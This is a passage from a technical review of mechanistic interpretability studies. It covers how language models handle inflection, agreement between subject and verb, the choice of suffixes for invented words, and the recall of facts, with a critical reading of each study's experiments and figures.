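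Some of the conflict arises because the studies measure success differently. The transplant made the correct past form the top token in only 7.8 percent of cases, which also counts as a failure by Xia and Kalita's standard.

The starting point probably matters more. In the early layers, the vector *s* for "walk" describes the current word, and the network still has to turn it into scores for the next one. Suppose a matrix *R* does this for all words and a later layer adds a past-tense vector *v*, so the result is *o* = *Rs* + *v*. Although the inflection itself is an addition, a formula that only adds something to *s* will fail because it lacks *R*. Merullo and colleagues intervened after this conversion, when the present form was already the top candidate. The word arithmetic of Feucht and colleagues is consistent with this explanation, since it was most accurate when they applied a matrix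 before adding and subtracting. They could cut that matrix from 4,096 directions to 256 without losing accuracy.

This does not explain why *W* works so well alone. The derivative of a constant is zero, so a vector *v* that the network adds regardless of the word would end up in *b*, and *W* would return "walk" instead of "walked". The success of *W*, at least on plurals, suggests that the push towards the new form depends on the word's own vector. One possibility is

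$$o = Rs + (c \cdot s)\,v$$

where *c* is a direction shared by all the words that can take the suffix. An active ReLU neuron with key *c* and value *v* adds exactly this second term. If *c* · *s* is about the same for every such word, the layer appears to add a fixed vector, and yet the whole formula is linear in *s* with no constant. The two studies could then be describing the same operation, though nobody has yet compared them on the same verbs and the same model.

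These results don't show that the feedforward layers are responsible, since the map covers every attention and feedforward layer between *s* and *o*. Xia and Kalita also did not test whether changing *s* along their maps changes the model's answer. They rely on the finding by Hernandez and colleagues that faithful maps also tend to be causally effective. The correlation between faithfulness and causal effect was 0.84 when the layer and other settings were chosen for causal effect, but 0.74 when they were chosen for faithfulness, which is closer to how Xia and Kalita chose theirs.

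### Invented words

In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko asked people to inflect invented words such as "wug", which they could not have memorised. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, adapted the idea to the choice between *a* and *an*. That choice follows a clear rule based on sound rather than spelling (*a university*, *an hour*), although it does not involve a suffix.

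They first trained a linear classifier to tell from a token's input vector whether it starts with a vowel sound. The training set contained only tokens whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana". On exceptions such as "hour" and "university", the classifier got 41 of 41, 39 of 41 and 49 of 50 right in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. When Kim and Lee removed the classifier's direction from all the vectors, a new classifier did no better than chance on ordinary tokens. They then made tokens that no model had seen:

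1. Draw a random vector that statistically resembles the input vectors of real tokens.
2. Remove its component along the vowel direction and put back a chosen amount.
3. Assign the result to an unused token, and place this token in a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ...".
4. Ask for an English translation and compare the probabilities of *a* and *an* after "I saw".

As the amount increased, all three models moved from *a* to *an*. Similar experiments with other models changed the Korean object particle, a Turkish case suffix, and Italian and French articles. The English article comes before the word it depends on, so the model has to predict that word before choosing the article. Kim and Lee found that the model does predict it, and that changing the vowel component of the predicted word reversed the choice of article in up to 84 to 90 percent of cases.

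This is the clearest evidence here of an operation that extends to new items. Kim and Lee say that "rule-like" describes the behaviour, and do not claim the model contains a symbolic rule. The operation also needs a list entry for each token, recording whether it starts with a vowel sound. The spelling of "university" is misleading, so this information must have come from training. Capital cities have much the same structure, with an entry for each word and a shared operation that uses it. The main difference is size, since the article needs only one bit per word and a capital needs about eight.

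The test has two limits. Models usually receive a real new word as familiar pieces, and the first piece already has its own value on the vowel direction. The same direction also had only weak and inconsistent effects when Kim and Lee asked the models outright whether an invented word began with a vowel sound, so a model can apply the pattern without being able to report on it.

### Rule or analogy

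A model that handles new words consistently may be following a rule, or it may be treating them like the most similar words it remembers. Both methods give the same answers when a pattern is perfectly regular. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) therefore studied a partly regular pattern, the choice between *-ity* and *-ness*. Adjectives in *-able* mostly take *-ity* (*availability*) and those in *-ish* take *-ness* (*selfishness*), while those in *-ive* and *-ous* vary.

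They compared GPT-J with two much simpler models from cognitive science, fitted to adjectives and nouns from GPT-J's own training data. The rule model extracts patterns such as "use *-ity* after *-tive*" and applies the most reliable one that fits. The analogy model keeps all its examples and adds up their similarity to the new word:

$$\text{support for -ness} = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{examples with -ness}} \text{similarity}(\text{new word}, j)$$

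It does the same for *-ity* and picks the suffix with more support. Each model came in two versions, one that counts every word once and one that counts every occurrence. The test used 50 invented adjectives for each ending, none of which appears in the training data. The table shows how often each simple model agreed with GPT-J.

| Ending | Rules, by word | Rules, by occurrence | Analogy, by word | Analogy, by occurrence |
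|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| *-ish* | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| *-ive* | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| *-ous* | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

For the invented word "pepulative", the rule model predicted *-ity*. GPT-J and the analogy model based on word occurrences both predicted *-ness*, because "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training data and "manipulativity" only 26 times.

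The analogy model's lead is small. For *-ive*, its advantage over the better rule model was not statistically significant, and even for *-ous* its predictions differed from GPT-J's on about 30 percent of the words. Hofmann and colleagues also argue from real words that if GPT-J formed "selfishness" by rule, its preference for attested nouns in *-ness* should be equally strong for rare and common ones. But for every ending they examined, including very regular ones such as *-less*, the preference was stronger when the attested noun was frequent. They conclude that GPT-J handles none of these endings by rule.

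That conclusion goes too far. The frequency effect is good evidence that GPT-J has memorized individual nouns, but a model could do that and also have a rule for words it hasn't memorized. A model trained to predict text will give a frequent word a higher probability even if it has such a rule. The study does show that correct suffixes on regular words don't prove there is a rule, and that memorized words affect GPT-J's output even when the word is regular.

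A feedforward layer sums values weighted by how well their keys match the input, which resembles the analogy model's sum of similarities. Analogy would therefore suit the layer well, but a layer that has learned a rule does the same arithmetic, so the resemblance doesn't show whether the layer uses analogy or a rule.

People seem to generalise differently. When 22 English speakers judged the same invented adjectives, analogy by word predicted their choices best, with 76 percent agreement for *-ive* and 64 percent for *-ous*. GPT-J reached 63 and 50 percent. The researchers lacked access to GPT-4's probabilities, so they questioned it directly, and it reached 44 and 40 percent, worse than chance. Both models are old, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems.

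*Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) trained transformers specifically to inflect Spanish verbs, for example to produce "pongas" from "pongo" and "ponga". They learned the irregular pattern, but none generalised it to 15 invented verbs the way 107 native speakers did. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) tested language models on 30 invented words in each of Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. A language's number of speakers predicted accuracy better than its grammatical complexity did. If languages with more speakers supply more training text, this suggests that the models need many examples even for patterns that a person could write down in a few lines.

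### Where inflection is readable, and when models learn it

A general operation on word forms needs access to the current form. Li and Subramani's probes suggest that this information is available in almost every layer. As in English, linear probes identified inflection in Chinese, German, French and Russian with more than 90 percent accuracy at most depths, and in Turkish with 80 to 90 percent. Lexemes became harder to identify in deeper layers, most sharply in Turkish, where accuracy fell from 95 to 25 percent. However, the lexeme probe has the harder task throughout, because there are far more lexemes than inflectional categories.

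In the middle layers, probes identified the lexeme from attention outputs with 20 to 40 percent accuracy, compared with 60 to 90 percent from the residual stream. The gap was much smaller for inflection. Feedforward layers could account for part of the difference, but these results don't isolate their contribution.

Li and Subramani could also change the inflection their probe detected in a word by adding a vector, such as the average difference between forms in *-ing* and forms in *-ed*. They judged success by the probe's output, not by what the model went on to write. The result therefore supports the idea that inflection lies along a few directions, but not that later layers use them.

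Models should learn rules earlier than most list entries, because each regular past tense in the training text can improve the handling of all the others, whereas a sentence about Warsaw mostly helps with facts about Warsaw. Li and Subramani compared saved versions of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B from different stages of training, and found that inflection was already easy to read in the earliest ones, while the representation of lexemes kept changing.

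In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities the model assigned to a right and a wrong continuation, such as "books." and "book." after "I love". The full stop rules out continuations such as "I love book clubs". They also tracked how similar the test words' vectors were to their final state.

| | Preference for the right form | Word vectors |
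|---|---|---|
| Pythia, start of rapid change | Before 100 million tokens | Well after 1 billion |
| Pythia, levelling off | 1 to 10 billion | After 100 billion |
| OLMo3, levelling off | 10 to 100 billion | About 2 trillion |

By the end, the right form was roughly 30 to 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model could have learned this early, along with pronoun agreement, because it had picked up a rule. It could also have learned frequent word pairs, which Chen and colleagues found that models pick up within a few training steps, since "love books" may be more common than "love book". The comparison with meaning is even weaker. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues treat a stable vector as a sign that the model has learned what a word means, but a vector can keep drifting long after the model uses the word correctly, and its stability doesn't show whether the model knows any facts. To settle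 the order of learning, researchers would need to test the same saved versions of one model on both invented words and factual questions.

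## Plural detectors and the choice of verb form

To form a past tense or a plural, a model changes a word already represented at the current position. To choose *are* in "The keys to the cabinet are", it also needs attention to carry the grammatical number of *keys* to the position before the verb. Agreement therefore helps to show the limits of what a feedforward layer does on its own.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, divide the task into three steps:

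1. Register whether the subject is singular or plural.
2. Carry this information to the position just before the verb.
3. Raise the scores of the verb forms that match.

The first and third steps each happen at a single position, so feedforward layers could do them.

By 2019, researchers had found components responsible for agreement in recurrent networks, an older design. Finlayson, Mueller and colleagues (2021) followed with *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*. More recent studies have narrowed the search to single neurons.

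### Measuring necessity and sufficiency

Yao and colleagues studied Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers (numbered from 0), each with eight attention heads and 8,192 feedforward neurons. They built pairs of sentence openings that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". They used 400 pairs to search for the circuit, the group of components responsible for subject-verb agreement, and another 192 to test it.

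Call one sentence of a pair *b* and its partner *s*. The agreement gap is the average of

$$\log \frac{p(\text{verb form that fits } b)}{p(\text{verb form that fits } s)}$$

The gap $G^b$ uses the probabilities after sentence *b*, and $G^s$ uses the same ratio after sentence *s*, so a model that gets agreement right has a positive $G^b$ and a negative $G^s$. In the unmodified model the gaps were +3.48 and −3.48, so the right form was typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one.

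The team then changed the activations of a group of components *C* in two ways. They either replaced them with their averages ($C \leftarrow \text{avg}$) or copied in the values from the partner sentence ($C \leftarrow s$):

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G^b - G^{C \leftarrow \text{avg}}}{G^b}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G^b - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^b - G^s}$$

Necessity is 100 percent if ablation leaves the model with no preference between the forms. Sufficiency is 100 percent if patching makes the model choose verbs as though it had read the other sentence. For the final circuit, the gap was +0.76 after ablation and −2.29 after patching:

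$$\frac{3.48 - 0.76}{3.48} = 78\%, \qquad \frac{3.48 + 2.29}{3.48 + 3.48} = 83\%$$

Ablation left the right verb form only about twice as likely as the wrong one, and patching made the wrong form about ten times as likely as the right one.

Here, "sufficient" means only that the circuit can control the choice of verb. The rest of the model keeps running during the test, so a high score does not mean that the circuit could produce the verb by itself.

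### Eighteen neurons and one attention head

The circuit contains ten neurons at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, and eight at the position before the verb, in layers 14 and 15. A single attention head in layer 13 lies between the two groups. The table gives the average activations of five of the neurons.

| Neuron | Position | Singular | Plural | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5, no. 3793 | Subject | −0.10 | 3.31 | Strengthens "plural" |
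| Layer 9, no. 5060 | Subject | −0.11 | 3.55 | Strengthens "plural" |
| Layer 14, no. 1160 | Before the verb | −0.06 | 2.88 | Favours *are*, *were*, *have* |
| Layer 14, no. 4146 | Before the verb | 1.67 | −0.05 | Favours *is*, *was*, *has* |
| Layer 15, no. 2511 | Before the verb | −0.05 | 1.36 | Opposes the correct plural form |

All ten subject neurons are plural detectors. Yao and colleagues measured them on 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns and on 144 other words, such as verbs and adjectives. The neurons fired strongly on plural nouns, but their response to singular nouns barely differed from their response to words that aren't nouns. Six of the ten distinguish plural from singular more strongly than any other neuron in their layer.

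Only three of the eight neurons before the verb favour the correct form. The other five work against it, and ablating all five widened the agreement gap by 25 percent. Yao and colleagues don't explain why a model would have such neurons. Geva and colleagues had also found strong negative effects on the leading word in the last few layers of GPT-2, so the opposition may have little to do with agreement itself.

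The attention head's output has 256 dimensions, but patching a single direction had a sufficiency of 71 percent, about the same as patching the whole head. Patching the other 255 dimensions had almost no effect. For agreement, the head therefore passes the later neurons roughly one number, indicating whether the subject is plural.

### How much the subject neurons contribute

The scores of 78 and 83 percent are weaker evidence about the plural detectors than they seem. The attention head alone scores 67 percent on necessity and 68 percent on sufficiency. When the experimenter also overwrites the head's output, the neurons before it can affect the answer only through routes that bypass the head. The combined scores therefore hardly test these neurons' proposed role in the circuit.

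Better evidence comes from tests that did not intervene on the head. Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons at the subject by a form of gradient attribution, then ablated and patched the top-ranked ones. In the final model, about 31 neurons were enough to bring both necessity and sufficiency to 50 percent. They also patched leading neurons one at a time, with and without holding the head's output fixed, and found that most of those that affected agreement did so mainly through this head. So neurons at the subject influence the verb, but ten of them are probably only part of the group that does.

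The team picked the circuit partly by hand. They started with 21 candidates, removed the three that mattered least and made several other judgement calls, so they don't present it as the complete mechanism. A second head, in layer 15, also carries number, as do neurons at the preposition. Still, patching the circuit's head together with all of the roughly 115,000 neurons in the layers and positions they considered gave a sufficiency of 88 percent, only five points more than the small circuit.

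They left out the first feedforward layer, layer 0, because ablating it does too much damage. When they replaced its output at the subject with an average, the probability of the correct verb typically fell by more than half, in both the artificial sentences and those from Wikipedia. The same change in layer 5 made almost no difference.

Yao and colleagues suggest that the first layer may build the information about grammatical number, which later neurons then amplify and pass on. The test can't confirm this, because the first layer may matter for every task, as GPT-2's first feedforward layer does.

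### New sentences, new words and an adverb

A circuit found with one type of sentence might depend on details of that type. Yao and colleagues tested theirs on other constructions, on 80 openings from Wikipedia, and on nouns and verbs they had not used to find it.

| Test | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "The guard near the doctors" (original type) | 78% | 83% |
| "The guard that liked the doctor" | 86% | 89% |
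| "The guard that the doctor liked" | 76% | 80% |
| "The guard" | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia sentences | 73% | 82% |
| 13 new subjects | | 82% |
| 36 new pairs of verb forms | | 85% |
| "The guard near the doctors often" | | 42% |

The result for new verbs is the most relevant to whether the model uses rules or lists. The original search used only forms of *be* and *have*, but the same circuit also controls the choice between *runs* and *run* or *thinks* and *think*, so it evidently favours singular or plural forms in general. However, these are all common words, so the test doesn't show what the circuit would do with a verb the model had never seen.

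Patching the circuit failed mainly on sentences with an adverb before the verb. The unmodified model handled these sentences well, with a gap of +3.70, but patching only reduced the gap to +0.56. The model still slightly preferred the verb that fitted the original subject.

Yao and colleagues suspect that the neurons before the verb respond only when the preceding word ends a noun phrase. That would make sense for a feedforward layer, since the vector at "often" differs in many ways from the vector at "doctors", even if both contain "plural subject". A different attention head could also carry the subject's number to the adverb. The model must have another way to use the subject's number to choose the verb form in these sentences, but nobody has yet searched for the components involved.

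### Agreement learned early, with fewer neurons later

Pythia's developers saved the models at many points during 143,000 training steps, so Yao and colleagues could follow agreement from the start. They used Pythia-1B and ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M, and counted a pair as correct only if the model preferred the right verb in both sentences. Up to step 512, the models chose singular verbs whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 2,000, less than 2 percent of the way through training, Pythia-1B got 99.0 percent of pairs right, and the median for the smaller models was 96.9 percent.

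Accuracy was slightly lower at the end (94.8 percent for Pythia-1B). The model's remaining errors were in sentences where the noun nearest the verb differed in number from the subject.

The mechanism changed much more than the accuracy. The table shows roughly how many subject neurons the team needed to reach 50 percent on both measures.

| Training step | Pythia-1B | Pythia-410M, run 1 | Pythia-410M, run 9 |
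|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 462 | 472 |
| 5,000 | 83 | 170 | 154 |
| 8,000 | 42 | 85 | 47 |
| 18,000 | 21 | 22 | 24 |
| 50,000 | 41 | 12 | 36 |
| 143,000 | 31 | 6 | 58 |

Most of the reduction happened early, and the later trend varied between runs. In most runs, the neurons that remained had already belonged to the earlier, larger groups. The exceptions were two of the smaller models, where training became unstable and the groups grew again with almost entirely different neurons. In one, the group grew from 35 neurons to 255, and only one neuron was in both.

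The attention heads changed as well. Early in training, Pythia-1B relied on two heads in layer 15. The layer-13 head became the most important by step 18,000, and many of the same neurons began to work through it instead. The most important head also changed in six of the ten smaller models.

Yao and colleagues compare this with grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and later replaces that solution with a more general one. The comparison is plausible because a large early group could contain separate associations for different nouns, but a smaller group isn't necessarily more general. Researchers would have to test whether the early and late circuits handle unfamiliar words differently.

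### Plural as the marked form

All ten subject neurons detect plurals, and none detects singulars. Linguists call the plural "marked" when a grammar represents it explicitly and treats the singular as its absence. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) argue in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* that language models represent English number this way.

They worked mainly with Pythia-70M, which has six layers, and used sparse autoencoders to break its internal vectors into features. A feature is a direction in the vector space, so it can combine the output of many neurons. To find features for number, they compared pairs such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park". They then replaced a feature's value on the noun in one phrase with its value in the other, and measured how much the choice of verb form shifted.

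They measured this over 367 pairs of verb forms instead of just *is* and *are*, since a feature that affects *has* and *have* may have more to do with the perfect tense than with number. They used only verbs whose forms are each a single token. Pythia has a token for "s" but rarely produces it after common verbs, because "goes" and "grabs" have tokens of their own.

For three of the four sentence types, the search in Pythia-70M found features that were high on plural nouns and low on singular ones, but none with the opposite pattern. Only the longest sentences produced some singular-noun features. Solinsky and Pakhomov then searched the input vectors of two larger models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They found only one singular-noun feature, in Llama, for one sentence type.

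The next table shows the effect of the strongest plural feature in each model, using sentences like "The men in the park". A score of 100 percent would mean that changing this one feature made the verb preference fully match that of the other sentence.

| Model | Lowering the feature on a plural noun | Raising it on a singular noun |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 63% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 47% | 25% |
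| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 67% |

In Pythia and Gemma, making a plural noun act like a singular one was easier than the reverse. This fits a default singular, which a model would need enough evidence of a plural to override. Llama shows the opposite pattern, so this asymmetry isn't a general property of language models. The near absence of singular features is stronger evidence for a default singular, although it depends on how the autoencoders happened to divide up the vectors. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that some of their features are duplicates.

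The plural detectors in Pythia-1B are consistent with this account. Singular nouns activate the important subject neurons about as little as adjectives do. If the model treated singular and plural alike, some of these neurons would probably respond to singular nouns. The models' preference for singular verbs early in training also fits, although it could have arisen simply because singular verbs were more common in the text.

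The default applies more clearly to nouns than to verbs. At the position before the verb, Pythia-1B has neurons that fire for singular subjects and favour *is*. Pythia-70M has an output feature that favours singular verbs, and a plural subject affects the verb form mainly by suppressing this feature. The singular neurons in Pythia-1B could work the same way, firing unless they receive a plural signal. Testing this would require measuring them on sentences that have a verb to predict but don't clearly show whether the subject is singular or plural.

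Solinsky and Pakhomov also find that, in Pythia-70M, the input vectors of nouns already contain plural features before any layer has processed them. The first feedforward layer contains plural-noun features too, and because it runs in parallel with attention, its output depends only on the current token. The layer therefore probably converts information already in the input vector for "dogs" into a form that later layers use, and doesn't have to work out from the context that the word is plural.

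The features in the input vectors are only partly abstract. One responds most to words for people (*men*, *workers*, *voters*), another to words for objects (*lamps*, *screws*, *batteries*), and a third to words from religion and the arts (*saints*, *poems*, *songs*). The first includes irregular plurals, so it doesn't simply detect a final "s". Some differences between nouns apparently remain when the model first detects number, and later components have to combine several kinds of plural into one choice of verb form.

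### Agreement neurons in a larger model

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for agreement neurons in Llama-3.1-8B using four types of sentence. They ranked neurons with 300 pairs of sentences per type and tested the result on another 40.

Their test was stricter than patching. They kept the top-ranked neurons active, replaced all the others with their averages, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived. They also did the reverse, replacing only the top-ranked neurons, which should remove the preference. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. (If a neuron matters at two positions in the sentence, it counts twice.)

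Yao and colleagues left the rest of the model running normally, whereas Arora and colleagues set every neuron outside the circuit to its average value, including neurons that do general processing of the words. The difference in their counts therefore doesn't mean that agreement takes ten times as many neurons in Llama as in Pythia-1B.

Circuits built from the separate coordinates of a feedforward layer's output needed about 100 times as many units as circuits built from its neurons. A likely reason is that the nonlinear function acts on neurons one at a time, but not on the coordinates of the output. Arora and colleagues ranked units using gradients computed through a version of the network in which each nonlinear function acts as a fixed multiplier. This took one backward pass instead of the ten they used for integrated gradients, and it found smaller circuits.

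The same approach works on facts. Arora and colleagues gave the chat version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They traced 257 neurons for the Dallas question, picked out 23 with clear descriptions, and sorted those neurons into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state.

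One neuron in layer 23 had the automatic description "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Arora and colleagues could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", on most of the questions by changing this neuron's activation. As with the neurons before the verb in Pythia-1B, a late neuron affects which of two related words the model outputs, while other components supply the subject or the state. This similarity in role doesn't show that the same neurons serve both grammar and facts.

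### What attention has to supply

When the subject is the last word before the verb, its number is already available at the position where the model predicts the verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that Pythia-70M can then choose the verb form without using attention to move number information between words. In "The man that the dog", the next verb should agree with "dog", and plural information at the position of "dog" affects the verb partly through a late feedforward layer.

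They found that attention copies grammatical number along two routes when other words come between the subject and the last word. One goes directly from the subject to the last word, and the other goes first to the word just after the subject and from there to the last word. The main head in Pythia-1B also draws on both places, taking number from the preposition about half as strongly as from the subject.

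Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, compared subjects such as "Alice", which takes *walks*, with "Alice and Bob", which takes *walk*. Neither name is plural, so a detector for plural nouns would presumably not fire on either. The model has to combine information from the two names and the word "and" to determine that the subject is plural, rather than copy the number from one word.

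Africa searched only for attention heads in GPT-2 small. For single names, 12 of the model's 144 heads reached 65 percent accuracy, compared with 70 percent for the full model. For "Alice and Bob", 23 heads reached only 53 percent, close to guessing, compared with 88 percent for the full model. The experiment disabled only heads and left the feedforward layers running, so the lost accuracy must come from heads the search excluded. Africa suggests that feedforward layers may hold some of the missing information about plurals. They may well be necessary too, but they couldn't make up for the missing heads.

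Attention can also copy number information to the wrong words. After "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should be singular, because its subject is "minister". In sentences with a plural main subject, Pythia-70M copies a plural feature onto all the words of the embedded clause, where it competes with the number of the nearer noun. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed this feature at the last word, the model's preference for a singular verb increased. A feedforward layer can turn "plural" into *are* for many different nouns and verbs, but it depends on attention to supply the number of the right noun.

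## How feedforward layers take part in recalling facts

When a model chooses between *is* and *are*, the text shows whether the subject is plural. But "Warsaw" does not appear in "The capital of Poland is", so some of the model's weights must hold the link between Poland and Warsaw. The case that feedforward layers hold such links rests largely on three studies, which looked at different positions in the sentence.

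### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for the neurons behind individual facts. They used BERT, an early Google model that fills in a blank from the text on both sides of it. The version they studied has 12 layers with 3,072 feedforward neurons each. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they examined only the neurons at the position of the blank and scored each one by an integrated gradient:

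$$\text{Attr}_i = \bar a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\,\bar a_i)}{\partial a_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's normal activation, and $P(\alpha\,\bar a_i)$ is the probability of the right answer when the activation is scaled by α. In practice, a sum over 20 steps approximates the integral.

A neuron that supports grammar or a particular wording could also get a high score. To filter out such neurons, the team compared differently worded prompts for the same fact:

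1. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score more than 20 percent of the highest score.
2. Keep only the neurons that pass this test for more than 70 percent of the prompts.
3. Raise or lower the 70 percent in steps of five points until the average number of neurons per fact is between two and five.

This gave 4.13 neurons per fact. The third step guarantees a number of about this size, so it isn't evidence that a fact occupies only a few neurons.

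Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for their high activation had almost no effect. The team selected neurons by much the same effect that it measured in the first test, because the integral, as the formula is written, is exactly the drop in probability from setting that one neuron to zero. Doubling is the better test, because the selection never used activations above the normal level.

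Dai and colleagues also measured the neurons on text from the web. The average activation was 0.485 when the text contained the subject and a blank in place of the answer. It was 0.019 when the text contained the subject and a blank in place of a random word. A neuron that responds whenever the missing word is a city could produce the same contrast.

Other neurons may respond to the wording of the relation. The neurons for Ireland's capital were most active (6.36) on a sentence calling Dublin "the capital and largest city of Ireland", and much less active (1.27) on one calling it an "iconic destination". Pairs of facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with only 0.09 for pairs with different relations. Some of the neurons therefore seem to be used for "capital of" facts in general. Zeroing the value vectors of the 20 neurons most common among facts about birthplaces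 doubled perplexity on birthplaces but raised it by only about 1 percent on other relations.

The team could also change an answer by editing these neurons. They left out neurons shared by many facts with the same relation, then subtracted the old answer's word vector from the remaining neurons' values and added a multiple of the new answer's vector. The new answer became the top prediction in 34 percent of cases, and in none when they edited random neurons instead. This shows that the neurons are active on the prompt and can influence the output. But the experimenters supplied the new answer themselves, so the edit would work on a suitably active neuron even if it had never stored the old answer.

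### Restoring one state at a time

Most of the neurons that Dai and colleagues found were in BERT's top layers, but Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found that feedforward layers had the strongest effect in the middle of the network. Their method, causal tracing, is the noise version of activation patching. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added noise to the token vectors of "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely. They then restored one internal state at a time to its value from the normal run and let the later layers continue.

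The indirect effect of a state is the probability it recovers:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{noise, state restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noise}}(\text{Seattle})$$

The team tried this at every token position and layer of GPT-2 XL on 1,000 facts. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. The strongest early effect was at the last token of the subject, where restoring the residual stream at layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feedforward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered up to 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

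In a second experiment, Meng and colleagues tested whether the model needs the feedforward layers' computation at the subject to recall the fact. They again restored the residual stream at the subject, but held the feedforward outputs there at their noisy values. Restoring the stream at the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring it at higher layers still worked almost as well as before. Holding the attention outputs at their noisy values instead did not produce a similar change. The answer therefore depends on something that the middle feedforward layers compute from the subject.

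The team proposed that these layers recall properties of the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They tested this by changing the weights of one feedforward layer to insert a new fact.

Causal tracing alone doesn't show that the restored layer stores the fact. The noise damages the whole identity of the Space Needle, so a feedforward output could help by identifying the subject again. Kaplan and colleagues found feedforward outputs that do this in Llama 2. The peak at layer 15 comes later than most word joining in models with GPT-2's type of position vectors, so recognizing the subject probably isn't the whole explanation. The peak may also be sharp partly because of the noise, since Zhang and Nanda found it much weaker when they swapped names instead of adding noise.

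Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the search for knowledge neurons to grammar in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* They point out that one study places facts in upper layers and the other in middle layers. The two studies used different models, but they also examined different positions in the text. Dai and colleagues looked only at the blank, where BERT predicts the answer, so their method could not have found a lookup at the word "Ireland".

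### From "Beats Music" to "Apple"

Causal tracing shows where the model needs its usual values but not what they contain. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) followed the contents from layer to layer in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly. One example is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model continues with "Apple".

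GPT-2 XL and GPT-J read from left to right, so they process the word "Music" before any word that shows the question is about the owner. At that position, the early and middle feedforward layers add many things associated with the company to the vector. To quantify this, the team applied vocabulary reading to the subject's last token and measured what share of the top 50 tokens, leaving out common words, occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose to nearly 50 percent in the higher layers. For Joe Montana, an American football player, the top tokens in GPT-J included "NFL" and "quarterback".

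Next, the words "is owned by" influence the last position, where the model has to make its prediction. In later layers, attention at that position draws on the vector at "Music" and extracts "Apple". The team tested these steps by disabling parts of the model over several consecutive layers:

| Part disabled | Effect |
|---|---|
| Early feedforward outputs at the subject's last token | Share of associated words falls by about 88% |
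| Attention outputs at the subject's last token | Share falls by less than 30% |
| Attention from the last position to the words outside the subject | Probability of the answer falls by 35–45% |
| Attention from the last position to the subject, in later layers | Probability of the answer falls by up to 60% |

The answer was the top token of at least one attention output at the last position for 68.2 percent of prompts, and of at least one feedforward output there for 31.3 percent. Both figures are for GPT-2 XL, where attention was therefore the more common route but not the only one. When the team gave attention the subject's vectors from earlier layers, before enrichment was complete, attention extracted the answer up to 50 percent less often.

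These experiments are good evidence that feedforward layers at the subject prepare information that attention later uses, but weaker evidence that the layers retrieve exact facts. The measure counts words associated with the subject, whether or not they answer a question about it. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens included "Jakarta" but also "Bangkok". When attention did extract the answer, that answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector. The vector may have held the answer in a form that ranking vocabulary tokens detects poorly, or the attention heads may have supplied part of the link between subject and answer. Zeroing ten layers of feedforward output could also prevent the model from recognising the name.

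Geva and colleagues tested only factual prompts, so their results don't show whether the vector for a verb such as "walk" collects its inflected forms in the same way.

### Enriching the subject and shifting the answer

Merullo and colleagues found feedforward layers in a different role, adding a vector at the last position that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". The two accounts differ in several ways:

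| | Enrichment | Late operation |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Last token of the subject | Last position of the prompt |
| Depth | Early and middle layers | Late layers |
| Input | The subject, often before the question is known | The subject and the relation |
| Added information | Many associations of one subject | A change that suits many subjects |
| New country | Needs its own information | Can use the same change |

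Both can be true of one model if attention copies some of the information about Warsaw from the position of "Poland" to the last position, and a late feedforward layer there then favours capitals over countries. The experiment by Lv and colleagues fits this sequence, because the simple formula they substituted for late feedforward outputs contained no list of capitals.

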